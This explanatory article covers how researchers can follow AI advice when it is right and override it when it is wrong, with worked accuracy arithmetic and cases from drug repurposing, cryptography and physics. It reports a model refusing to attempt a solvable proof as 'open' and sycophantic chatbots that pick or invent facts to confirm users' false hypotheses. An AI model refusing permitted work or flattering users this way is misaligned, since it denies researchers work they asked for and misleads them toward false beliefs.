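# Selective reliance on AI advice in scientific research

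## What does it mean to rely selectively on AI advice in research?

Selective reliance on AI advice means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In research, the advice may be a ranking of hypotheses, a predicted result, a label for a cell or a verdict on a proof. A scientist who misjudges the advice can keep pursuing a false idea or abandon a true one. This choice is now common in research. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

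Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University had to decide whether to test an AI's hypotheses about which existing drugs might stop liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows chronic liver injury. The hypotheses came from Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system suggested inhibitors of three targets that affect which genes a cell switches on: the HDAC enzymes, BRD4 and DNMT1. Peltz picked two other targets from the literature. The group then tested drugs against all five in miniature livers grown from human stem cells. The HDAC and BRD4 inhibitors blocked fibrosis at doses that did not harm the cells. The DNMT1 inhibitor failed and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets also failed.

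Perfectly selective reliance would have meant testing the HDAC and BRD4 inhibitors and leaving DNMT1 alone. The group could afford to test everything, so the bad recommendation cost it one failed experiment. A laboratory with money for two experiments would have had to tell good advice from bad beforehand. (Five targets are far too few to rank the system against the scientist, and a drug that works in miniature livers may still fail in patients.)

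### Reliance, trust and the four outcomes

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define reliance as behaviour: a person either adheres to an AI recommendation or overrides it. Since the recommendation is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

- **Correct adherence:** the person follows right advice.
- **Wrong adherence:** the person follows wrong advice.
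- **Correct override:** the person rejects wrong advice.
- **Wrong override:** the person rejects right advice.

The Stanford group followed all three of Co-Scientist's suggestions, which makes two correct adherences, one wrong adherence and no overrides.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice too often, and under-reliance means overriding correct advice too often. Schoeffer and colleagues instead describe both in terms of the overall rate, with over-reliance as overriding too few recommendations and under-reliance as overriding too many. But a rate that looks right can hide both errors. Suppose an AI gives ten recommendations, nine of them correct, and a researcher follows nine and overrides one. If the researcher overrode a correct one, they also followed the wrong one. They lacked discernment, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Selective reliance takes more than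 discernment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, quotes a definition that also requires people to act on the difference they notice.

Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole that builds up over time, whereas reliance happens case by case. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. A postdoc with a deadline, for example, may use a tool she distrusts. Raees and Papangelis add that people can come to trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. High trust scores on a questionnaire therefore do not show whether scientists follow the right recommendations.

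### Four routes to a false theory or a lost hypothesis

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each lead researchers to accept false theories or miss true ones, depending on what the AI advises. When the AI recommends pursuing a hypothesis, over-reliance can lead a researcher to accept a false one, and under-reliance can lead them to miss a true one. When the AI recommends rejecting a hypothesis, a researcher who follows wrong advice drops a valid hypothesis, and one who overrides correct advice keeps a false one.

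*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts by researchers who worked with Google's models. One account concerns a cryptography preprint that announced a major result on SNARGs, very short certificates that a computation is correct. The Google researchers had a model review the paper, then criticise and revise its own review twice. The final review identified a gap between the preprint's definition, which required certain digests of a proof to agree for every choice of random numbers, and its construction, which made them agree only with high probability. An attacker could search for random numbers that made the digests disagree and use them to forge a certificate for a false statement. Two outside cryptographers confirmed that the gap was fatal, though they noted that the model had also flagged less relevant issues. The team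 that wrote the preprint agreed and added a warning in red to the paper. Dismissing the whole review because of the less relevant issues would have left the error in place.

In the other case, the AI's negative advice was wrong. A researcher wanted a proof of a conjecture about Steiner trees, the shortest networks that connect a set of points. One model proposed using the Kirszbraun extension theorem, then dropped the idea because it would not give an elementary proof, though nobody had asked for one. A second model refused to try, on the ground that the problem was open and could not be solved. The researcher removed the source paper from the prompt, pressed for details and later supplied the first model's abandoned idea, and the second model completed the proof.

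The remaining mistake is to reject something the AI was right to endorse, which nearly happened with an experiment in quantum optics. The physicist Mario Krenn's group used an optimisation program to design a way of entangling two photons, or putting them in a single shared quantum state, when the two had never interacted. The design looked nothing like the accepted one from 1993. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. Instead of throwing the design out, the group checked it with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a team in China confirmed that the experiment worked.

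| The AI's advice | The researcher's error | What happens to the hypothesis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a false hypothesis | Follows it (wrong adherence) | A false hypothesis stays alive | Guan and colleagues tested a DNMT1 inhibitor against fibrosis on the AI's suggestion, and it failed |
| Rejects a valid hypothesis | Follows it (wrong adherence) | A valid hypothesis is lost | Near miss: in the Steiner tree case that Woodruff and colleagues describe, the researcher pursued a route the AI had dropped, and it worked |
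| Endorses a valid hypothesis | Overrides it (wrong override) | A valid hypothesis is lost | Near miss: Krenn, as Quanta Magazine tells it, first took a working design for a mistake |
| Rejects a false hypothesis | Overrides it (wrong override) | A false hypothesis stays alive | Near miss: the cryptographers in Woodruff and colleagues could have dismissed a real gap as noise |

Three of the four examples are near misses, probably because mistaken rejections are hard to detect. When a laboratory tests a false hypothesis, there is a record of the failure, but when it drops a valid one, usually no experiment follows and nobody learns that the decision was wrong. Good ideas can go unused for a long time this way. When the physicist Rana Adhikari's team used AI to redesign the LIGO gravitational-wave detector, the program found a technique that probably rests on principles Russian physicists had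 worked out decades earlier but no one had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that the design would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive all along. AI played no part in that neglect, but a wrongly overridden AI recommendation would be just as hard to notice.

The four routes are not equally common either, because current systems endorse much more readily than they reject. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in their own preprints. Three models also rated the hypotheses on the same scale. The scientists scored weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle, and telling them to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists'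 above 0.35 on any dimension. When a judge endorses almost every hypothesis, its endorsement adds little information, because the share of true hypotheses among those it endorses stays close to the base rate, the share that are true among all those it judged. The judges were models from 2025, and the cryptography case suggests that a demanding review procedure can get useful rejections from a model, but a researcher who simply asks for an opinion should still expect approval.

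### Where advice enters research

AI advice enters research most visibly in the choice of hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks its own hypotheses by tournament. Agents compare the hypotheses, and each win or loss raises or lowers a hypothesis's Elo rating, a type of score used in chess. A high rating means that a hypothesis beat its rivals in the system's own comparisons, and no laboratory results go into the rating.

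Other advice predicts results. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists have some basis for deciding when to believe it. AI also labels data, a more routine use that is easier to overlook. In the liver study, an automated tool sorted the cells into seven groups, while sorting them by known marker genes gave sixteen. Conclusions about which cells a drug affects depend on such groupings. Another use is interpreting measurements. One model found a formula for the density of dark matter clumps that fits the data better than the human-made one, but the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who worked on it, told Quanta Magazine that the formula lacks "the story about how you get there". Accepting that it describes the data therefore takes less trust than accepting it as a physical explanation.

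Proof checking and peer review come at the end of the process, when a negative verdict matters most. Google has used the review procedure that caught the cryptography gap to give authors preliminary feedback on submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

A researcher may see the AI's advice together with the question and make a single decision, which Schoeffer and colleagues call concurrent assistance. In sequential assistance, she decides alone, sees the advice and then decides again.

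The sequential design lets an experimenter see who changed their mind. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used it with 46 online participants, who judged from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants whose first judgement was right could keep it or accept wrong advice, and those whose first judgement was wrong could keep it or switch to correct advice. When the first judgement and the advice agreed, the experiment could not measure reliance, because a participant who kept an answer may have been following the AI or relying on their own judgement. The researchers also noticed that repeated advice could affect later first judgements, so after a few dozen rounds with the same tool, these may no longer be independent of it.

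Researchers often ask AI about ideas they already favour, which makes their reliance hard to classify when the AI agrees. Suppose a scientist believes a false hypothesis, an AI endorses it, and the scientist keeps believing it. Raees and Papangelis describe three conventions for scoring this case. The traditional one counts it as over-reliance. A newer one, now about as common, doesn't score it because the advice changed no decision. A third, which only two of the 22 studies use, records it as "detrimental reliance". The scientist may well have become more confident in the false hypothesis, but a measure based only on changed decisions will miss that.

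In everyday research, AI advice is mostly concurrent, meaning that researchers see the AI's ranked list before they have written down an opinion. After that, no one can observe whether a person "chose" the question the AI ranked first. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes this point and recommends that a named researcher answer for each question pursued, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. This settles who is responsible, but it cannot show whether the researcher relied on the AI, since people can find good reasons for a choice they would never have made unprompted.

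Asking for a first judgement also has drawbacks. People can anchor on their initial guess and discount advice that would have corrected it, and many real decisions have no such step. Yet 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this sequential design, and 20 tested lay people or crowd workers. The definitions also apply to scientists, but the measured rates of each error may not, because specialists know more about the question and have more at stake in the answer.

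### Why research is harder than the usual experiment

Most experiments on AI advice offer two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, so anyone who overrides a wrong recommendation chooses the right answer. With three possible diseases, a participant who correctly doubts a recommendation of "dengue" can still choose influenza when the patient has a cold. In research, the number of alternatives isn't fixed, and the correct one may not be among those considered. If Peltz had rejected the AI's DNMT1 suggestion and spent the money on one of his own targets, he would have been right to reject it but would still have tested a drug that fails.

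The other difficulty is that the right answer in science may take years to appear, whereas in an experiment the researchers know it from the start. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts that he described the problem to Co-Scientist before publishing, and within two days it returned five explanations, with his team's own ranked first. Penadés could recognise the right answer because he already had it. Another group would have needed a great deal of laboratory work to find out which of the five plausible explanations was correct.

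More advice makes this worse. Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, expects ideas to become abundant and easy to produce while testing stays slow and expensive. Imperial College London's *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* likewise warns that experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot grow as fast as the supply of ideas. A cell culture, for example, takes as long to grow as it did before. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

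Delay also makes "correct advice" harder to define. When an AI rates a hypothesis as promising, the rating may mean only that the hypothesis deserves a test, and even a false hypothesis can deserve one if the test takes few resources and the possible gain is large. If so, the DNMT1 suggestion may have been reasonable advice that turned out badly. Counting it as wrong adherence relies on hindsight, because nobody can tell which of the four outcomes a decision belongs to before the result comes in.

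When the correct answer is unknown, evaluators often use expert opinion instead. Gottweis and colleagues had specialists rank the output of Co-Scientist and other models on 11 research problems, but they warn that such ratings are subjective and "not objective ground truth". Bao and colleagues likewise evaluated their AI judges against scientists' opinions. By this standard, a researcher who rejects the AI's advice and agrees with her colleagues counts as right, even if they are all wrong about the hypothesis.

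## How do following and overriding AI advice change the share of correct decisions?

A person who follows every AI recommendation is right as often as the AI, so only overriding recommendations can make the person more or less accurate than the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what this means for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hypothesis deserves a test or whether a proof holds. Their results are arithmetic, so they apply to scientists unchanged, unlike error rates measured in lay participants or clinicians.

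### Why the overrides decide the outcome

Schoeffer and colleagues express each of the four outcomes as a percentage of all recommendations. The AI was right in every correct adherence and every wrong override. The final decision is right in every correct adherence and every correct override, because with only two options, anyone who rejects the wrong answer chooses the right one. So:

- AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides
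- Final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

Subtracting AI accuracy from final accuracy cancels out correct adherence:

- Final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

A person makes more correct decisions than the AI alone only if more than half of their overrides are correct. Schoeffer and colleagues call any such gain complementarity, though they compare the result with the AI alone and not with the person alone.

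Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations and 90 are correct. The table shows what four different researchers would make of them.

| What the researcher does | Correct adherence | Wrong adherence | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 72 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 74 |
| Overrides 12, of which 8 are wrong advice | 86 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 94 |
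| Overrides 30, including all the wrong advice | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The researcher who reaches 94 is very good at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. She rejects 80% of the wrong ones and only about 4% of the correct ones, so she is 18 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one. She would need a ratio of nine to do as well as someone who follows all the advice, because there are nine correct recommendations for every wrong one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, she would need a ratio of 99. A more accurate AI thus makes it harder for a person to improve on its advice, even if the person's judgement stays the same.

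Overriding AI advice can lower the share of correct decisions. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether people were being deceptive, with help from a model that was right about 90% of the time. The participants were right 76% of the time, so for every 100 decisions, they rejected about 14 more correct model judgments than incorrect ones.

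With more than two options, the standard is higher still, since a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence, of which it answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. If these rates held evenly across the questions, about 30 of every 41 rejections would have been of wrong advice, but those 30 would have produced only about nine right answers, while the other 11 would have discarded right ones.

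### How many overrides are too many

The researcher in the last row of the table caught every error and still did worse than the AI. There were only ten wrong recommendations to catch, so at least 20 of her 30 overrides had to be mistakes. To improve on an AI, a person must make fewer than twice as many overrides as the AI makes errors. In terms of adherence, the person must follow more than this share of the advice:

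- Adherence threshold = 2 × AI accuracy − 100%

For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 40%. It rises to 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and to 98% for one that is right 99% of the time. A scientist who rejects a quarter of the suggestions from a 90% accurate tool can't improve on it, however well she chooses. (She may not know the tool's accuracy, of course, and then she can't tell which side of the threshold she is on.)

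Following too much advice has no such cut-off. Someone who follows 99 of the 100 recommendations and overrides one wrong one gets 91 right, which is one more than by following all 100, though nine errors remain.

Above the threshold, improvement is possible but not guaranteed. A person who follows 90 of the 100 recommendations may get anywhere from 80 to 100 decisions right, depending on which ten she overrides. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) described an earlier form of this range in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. If an AI was right two-thirds of the time and a person followed two-thirds of its advice, final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

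### What to expect from a person without discernment

Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong rejects both at the same rate. Of the recommendations such a person follows, the share that are right equals the AI's accuracy. Of those the person overrides, the share that are wrong equals the AI's error rate. Schoeffer and colleagues add up the two parts:

- Expected accuracy = adherence × AI accuracy + (100% − adherence) × (100% − AI accuracy)

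If the AI is right 90% of the time, a researcher who overrides 20 of 100 recommendations at random will be correct in 80% × 90% + 20% × 10%, or 74%, of decisions. Every ten additional random overrides would mean eight fewer correct decisions. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, people who can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones do best by following all of them, which only matches the AI's accuracy.

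The deception experiment shows why accuracy alone is not enough to diagnose the problem. A participant could reach 76% accuracy by overriding 17 or 18 of 100 recommendations at random, or by overriding 20 and being right on three of them, which is slightly better than chance.

Discernment also depends on the AI's errors having some pattern. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all the errors are random, it is best to rely on whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. A biologist may learn that a tool mislabels a particular rare cell type and override it there. If its mistakes were scattered over all cell types without any visible sign, she wouldn't know which labels to change, even if she knew the overall error rate.

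### A break-even test for interventions

A warning, an explanation or a compulsory second look doesn't change the AI's accuracy, so its effect on the number of correct final decisions equals the correct overrides it adds minus the wrong overrides it adds. It makes final decisions more accurate only if most of the overrides it adds are correct or, when it makes people override less, if most of the overrides it prevents would have been wrong.

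An intervention can reduce over-reliance and still lower the share of correct decisions. Suppose researchers follow all 100 of an AI's recommendations, 90 of which are correct. A warning then leads them to override ten. Four of the overrides catch errors and six reject good advice. Wrong adherence falls by 40%, from ten cases to six, but the number of correct decisions drops from 90 to 88. An evaluation that measures only over-reliance would miss this drop. This is a risk in the literature, because of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report over-reliance as a metric and only eight report under-reliance.

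An intervention can also raise appropriate reliance without making people better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 points in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect on adherence did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants followed somewhat more advice overall, which on balance raised appropriate reliance, but the result gives no reason to think they had become better at spotting mistakes.

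Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two interventions improve accuracy equally but change adherence to AI advice in opposite directions. The AI is right 70% of the time, and people who can't tell good advice from bad follow half of it, so they get 50% of decisions right. One intervention cuts adherence to 30%, and all the advice people still follow is right. The other raises adherence to 90%, and every remaining override is a mistake. Both bring accuracy to 60%, but people in a laboratory using the first intervention would reject all 30 wrong recommendations in every 100, while those using the second would follow all 30.

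### Telling discernment from luck

A person can beat an AI by chance, especially when there are few decisions. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven chosen at random. The person does better than the AI only by following at least six of the right ones, which has a probability of 18.3%. If the AI gets only six right and the person still follows seven, the probability of beating it is 33.3%.

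More cases help distinguish discernment from luck only if they include enough overrides. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 60 of them correct, and a person follows 95. If the person chooses the five overrides at random, they will still make more correct decisions than the AI 31.4% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, five random overrides would beat it less than 1% of the time, because at least three would have to be among the ten wrong recommendations. So a few stories about scientists who correctly overruled an AI are weak evidence of discernment, particularly if nobody recorded the overrides that turned out badly.

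To measure how well people choose their overrides, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score called Q. For a given adherence and AI accuracy, there is a worst and a best possible final accuracy, and Q gives the person's position between them:

- Q = (final accuracy − worst possible accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − worst possible accuracy)

The researcher who overrides 12 recommendations could have got between 78 and 98 decisions right. She gets 94 right, so her Q is (94 − 78) ÷ (98 − 78), or 0.8. The researcher who overrides 20 at random could have got between 70 and 90 right and gets 74, for a Q of (74 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70), or 0.2.

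Q depends on AI accuracy because its formula uses the worst and best possible results, which vary with that accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless describe Q as independent of AI accuracy and use it to compare experiments on explanations that had different AIs. The dependence matters most for people who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If the share of advice they follow is at least equal to the AI's accuracy, their expected Q is 1 minus that accuracy, which is 0.1 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one that is right 60% of the time. A Q of 0.3 would therefore be better than chance with the first AI and worse than chance with the second. Comparing Q across AIs makes sense only alongside the value that random overriding would have produced for each.

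Q also becomes erratic when people override few recommendations. Someone who overrides only one recommendation out of 100 has a Q of 1 if that recommendation was wrong and 0 if it was right.

### What a first human answer adds

The framework counts agreement with the AI as adherence, even when the scientist would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by using the sequential design and keeping only the cases where the first answer differs from the AI's. From these they calculate two ratios:

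- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Perfect selective reliance would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. They interpret the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. Put side by side, however, the numbers suggest something else. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where switching helped and in 28% of the cases where it hurt. They were reluctant to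 change their minds, and whether the advice was right made almost no difference. (With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, which is a somewhat larger gap.)

The two ratios also don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs. The researchers in this experiment selected the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Random overrides don't change the expected number of correct decisions when the AI is 50% accurate, but they lower it considerably when the AI is highly accurate. For example, a scientist who would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly alone and an AI that answers 90 correctly would disagree on 34 questions if their errors were unrelated. The AI would be right on 27 of these and the scientist on seven. If she behaved like the participants who got no explanations, she would accept about eight of the 27 good corrections and resist about five of the seven bad ones.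 With the 63 questions they both got right, she would have 76 correct answers, compared with 70 alone and 90 if she always followed the AI.

A larger set of data shows the same imbalance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists or doctors performing colonoscopies, while others judged online reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes or the risk that a defendant would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's first answers, they accepted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. In every 100 cases, people therefore overrode the AI wrongly about 14 times and correctly about ten times,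 so overriding it caused more errors than it prevented. These figures are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice were right more often than the AI.

Berger and colleagues interpret the pattern using signal detection theory, which considers separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice. They find that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and also accept too little advice overall. People who accept too little could make more correct decisions simply by following more of it, but once they follow the right amount, they can improve only by learning which advice to reject.

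### Measuring the loss in payoffs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the same two problems but measure each as a loss in expected payoff. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

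If we assume for simplicity that an ideal decision-maker always knows who is right, that person would get 97 questions correct, because the AI and the scientist are both wrong on only three. The scientist with 76 correct answers followed the AI in ten of the 34 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only ten times would do so only where the AI is right and the scientist is wrong, and would get 80 correct. So of the 21 answers by which the scientist falls short of 97, 17 are due to following the AI too rarely and four to choosing the wrong cases.

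In the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the balance could be very different. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, crowd workers answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this did little to lower their accuracy. Nearly all their shortfall from the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained hardly anything from looking at their answers. An experiment like that can't show whether an intervention helps people complement an AI, because the people have almost nothing to add.

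Counting errors can even mislead about whether a researcher relies on AI too much or too little. If she overrides four of 100 recommendations from the earlier 90% accurate AI, one correctly and three wrongly, she gets 88 decisions right, two fewer than if she had always followed it. Yet nine of her 12 errors came from following wrong advice, which by the usual definition is over-reliance. Guo and colleagues see a contradiction here and argue for judging reliance by what the person could expect at the time. They cite Fok and Weld, who call this strategy-graded reliance, as opposed to outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. A laboratory still waiting for results can use only the strategy-graded version, and even that requires some estimate of how often the AI and the scientist are right.

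### How base rates change the value of advice

An AI's endorsements can be much more or less accurate than its rejections, and its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and an AI correctly judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones.

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share of this advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
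| AI endorses | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| AI rejects | 10 | 810 | 98.8% |

The AI is right about 900 of the 1,000 hypotheses, but only half of those it endorses are true. Its endorsement is still useful because it raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 50%. But a scientist who takes "90% accurate" to mean that 90% of endorsed hypotheses are true will expect too many of them to succeed.

Doctors also neglect base rates when they interpret medical tests. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening in a group where 1% of women have the disease. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer, because most positive results are false alarms. People, including physicians, often put that figure at 80%, which is the test's detection rate. In their symptom-checking experiment,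 AI advice could make this neglect worse. When the model had learned from data with too many dengue cases, its bias and the lay participants' tendency to ignore how rare dengue is reinforced each other.

The base rate can also change while the AI stays the same. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, 90% of the endorsements would be right. If only ten were true, the AI would endorse nine true hypotheses and 99 false ones, so about one endorsement in 12 would be right. A group that switches from using a tool on a short list of well-supported candidates to running it on every compound in a library should expect the tool's recommendations to fail much more often.

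By the break-even test, overriding endorsements is more likely to improve accuracy than overriding rejections. Endorsements in the example are right half the time, so overriding them at random doesn't change accuracy on average, and a scientist even slightly better than chance at spotting the wrong ones will tend to improve it. Rejections are right 98.8% of the time. Only ten of the 820 are wrong, so a scientist who overrides 20 or more of them can't improve accuracy. If every error counts the same, a scientist with limited time would do better to question the endorsements.

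### When one error costs more than the other

Errors in research rarely matter equally. Pursuing a false hypothesis may waste one test, while a true hypothesis that is dropped may never be tested. Accuracy gives both errors the same weight, which makes it misleading when few hypotheses are true. An AI that rejected all 1,000 hypotheses would also be right 900 times, but the laboratory would discover nothing.

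Accuracy can therefore fall while the research improves. Suppose a scientist with good judgement tests 30 of the 820 rejected hypotheses and three are true. Her success rate is 10%, compared with about 1% for random picks. But the other 27 overrides are wrong, so the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 87.6%. Her overrides still benefit the research if finding a true hypothesis is worth more than nine failed tests.

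The reverse can happen with the endorsed hypotheses. If the laboratory saves money by dropping 60 of the 180, and 45 of these are false and 15 true, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The laboratory avoids 45 failed tests but gives up 15 discoveries, so it benefits only if a discovery is worth less than avoiding three failed tests. More generally, to break even, the number of correct overrides multiplied by the gain from each must at least equal the number of wrong overrides multiplied by the loss from each.

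Schoeffer and colleagues suggest F-scores as an alternative to accuracy when the two errors differ in importance. An F-score combines precision, here the share of followed recommendations that are right, with recall, the share of right recommendations that the person follows. Weighting precision more heavily makes following wrong advice count for more than overriding right advice. This suits settings where all the advice recommends the same kind of action. In hypothesis selection, however, the F-score treats the same loss as two different errors. A scientist can lose a true hypothesis by following a mistaken rejection, which lowers precision, or by overriding a correct endorsement, which lowers recall. The payoff approach of Guo and colleagues avoids this problem because it can assign a separate value to each combination of decision and truth. Someone still has to say how many failed tests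 a discovery is worth, and in basic research nobody may know.

The asymmetry favours keeping a hypothesis alive only when a later test would catch it if it were false. If a biologist accepts a wrong cell label, it may go straight into a dataset and affect every analysis that uses it, with no experiment designed to find the error. A flawed proof that a reviewer accepts on an AI's advice can also go undetected if other mathematicians cite the theorem without checking it. A rejected proof, by contrast, usually goes back to its authors, who have good reason to defend it.

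## How can agreeable AI make a researcher surer of a false hypothesis?

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that an AI's answer doesn't depend on what the researcher already believes. A sycophantic AI's answer does, because it tends to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If a biologist mentions her favourite hypothesis to such an AI, it may simply repeat the hypothesis as advice, which makes her surer of it even if it is false.

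Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that agreeable AI can make even someone who reasons flawlessly surer of a false hypothesis. This can happen without the AI inventing anything, if it chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world.

### The argument with two hypotheses

Suppose a researcher wants to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers, and knows that 2-4-6 fits it. She is considering a narrow rule, "even numbers that go up by two", and a broad rule, "any three even numbers". She thinks they are equally likely, but the broad rule is true. Suppose also that a fifth of the sequences drawn from the broad rule go up by two.

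An unbiased AI draws new sequences from the true rule, whatever her opinion. Four out of five break the narrow rule, and any sequence that does, such as 10-4-28, eliminates it. The chance that the narrow rule survives three sequences is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

A sycophantic AI chooses examples that fit the researcher's hypothesis. If she proposes the narrow rule, that the numbers go up by two, it shows her a sequence drawn from that rule, such as 8-10-12. She updates with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. A sequence that goes up by two is certain under the narrow rule and has a 20% probability under the broad one, so each example multiplies her odds in favor of the narrow rule by five.

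| Examples seen | Odds for the narrow rule | Her confidence in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 96.2% |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 99.2% |

Her arithmetic would be correct if the examples were a fair sample. But this AI would have shown her a sequence that goes up by two whichever rule was true, so the examples are equally probable under both rules and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 1.

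Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations bring a group of users no closer to the truth on average, if the share who name each hypothesis matches how strongly they believe in it. Suppose 1,000 researchers are in the same position and half name the narrow rule. After three examples, those 500 are 99.2% sure of it. The other 500 name the broad rule, so the AI draws from the broad rule, and 496 of them see a sequence that eliminates the narrow one. The remaining four see only sequences that go up by two and also become 99.2% sure of the narrow rule. Average confidence in the narrow rule is still 50%, but nearly everyone is now close to certain, and about half of them are wrong. If the researchers had started out 90% confident in the narrow rule, the average would have stayed at 90%.

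### Would true facts or a warning help?

The argument depends on a user who doesn't know how the AI picks its examples, so the obvious remedy is to tell her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated users who reason perfectly in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports on one. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the true hypothesis and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.

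With a chatbot that always agreed and could make facts up, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because accurate citations do not protect a user from biased selection. If the user favours the false hypothesis, at least one of the two facts the chatbot chooses from will support it 64% of the time, and the chatbot can report that one. This is slightly more often than the 60% she would expect if the false hypothesis were true.

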